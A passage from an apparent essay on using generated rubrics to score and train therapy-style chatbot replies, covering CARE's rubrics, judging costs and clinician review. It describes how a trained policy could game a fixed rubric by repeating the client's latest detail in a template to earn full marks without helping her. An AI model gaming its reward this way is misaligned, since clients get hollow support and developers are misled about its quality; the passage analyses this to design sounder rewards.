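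The reply contains no question marks and attributes the balanced thought to other people, so a lenient judge could give it 1.0, the same score as the specific reply. But it still gives the client three things to answer and suggests a conclusion to her.

A strict judge would catch this, but it would miss a template that meets every criterion. Suppose the client answers that her boss looked annoyed, and the policy writes, "Seeing your boss look annoyed feels rotten. What did he say or do after that?" If the rubric keeps the same form from turn to turn, the policy can keep earning full marks by repeating the client's latest detail and asking for another observation. The client never gets to consider why her boss might have looked annoyed. Dropout would hardly help, because the template satisfies whichever criteria remain.

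A good generator would move on and reward a question about what else could explain the look. But CARE's published rubrics show how hard it is to avoid rewarding repetition. In one, a person wants to contact a friend they haven't seen for a long time. To score 4 out of 5 for staying grounded in the context, a reply must explicitly mention details such as the friend's silence, and a policy can do this by copying them from the context.

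### What a tailored rubric costs

Most developers could afford the extra computing. A run the size of Baldo and colleagues', with 6,400 groups of 16 replies, would need one rubric per group. CARE's training rubrics averaged 971 words, so scoring every reply would require the judge to process about 100 million words of rubric. At the prices Yang and colleagues quote, that would cost roughly $20 with GPT-4o-mini and $400 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, excluding the conversations and the judge's output. Judging each criterion in a separate call would multiply the number of calls by about eight.

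The noise from generated rubrics is harder to plan for. The same reply to the same client can score differently under two rubrics. Scoring all the replies in a group with one rubric keeps each comparison fair, but a poor rubric then misdirects the whole group's update.

Clinical review is the largest burden of fitting rubrics to clients. Clinicians can debate two fixed criteria in an afternoon, but 6,400 rubrics with about eight criteria each contain some 50,000. Clinicians would also disagree about many of these, as psychiatrists did when rating chatbot replies. One of CARE's published cases concerns a parent who takes a son's withdrawal as proof of personal failure. The generator gave affective empathy a weight of 0.45 and cognitive empathy 0.30. A CBT therapist might reverse those weights because the parent's interpretation is what needs examining, while a colleague might insist on comfort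 first. The −3 for supplying a balanced thought is just as debatable, since a therapist may reasonably complete one thought record to demonstrate the exercise.

A developer could have clinicians write a short list of penalties and safety criteria that apply to every reply, and leave only the client-specific criteria to the generator. Gunjal and colleagues' results offer some support for this division. Their score did not change when they removed from the rubric the faults that a language model had listed, and they suggest that anticipating a model's failures often takes human intuition and expertise. Clinicians could base their list on faults from earlier runs, much as Dynalize bases its penalties on recent replies. They could also check a sample of the client-specific criteria.
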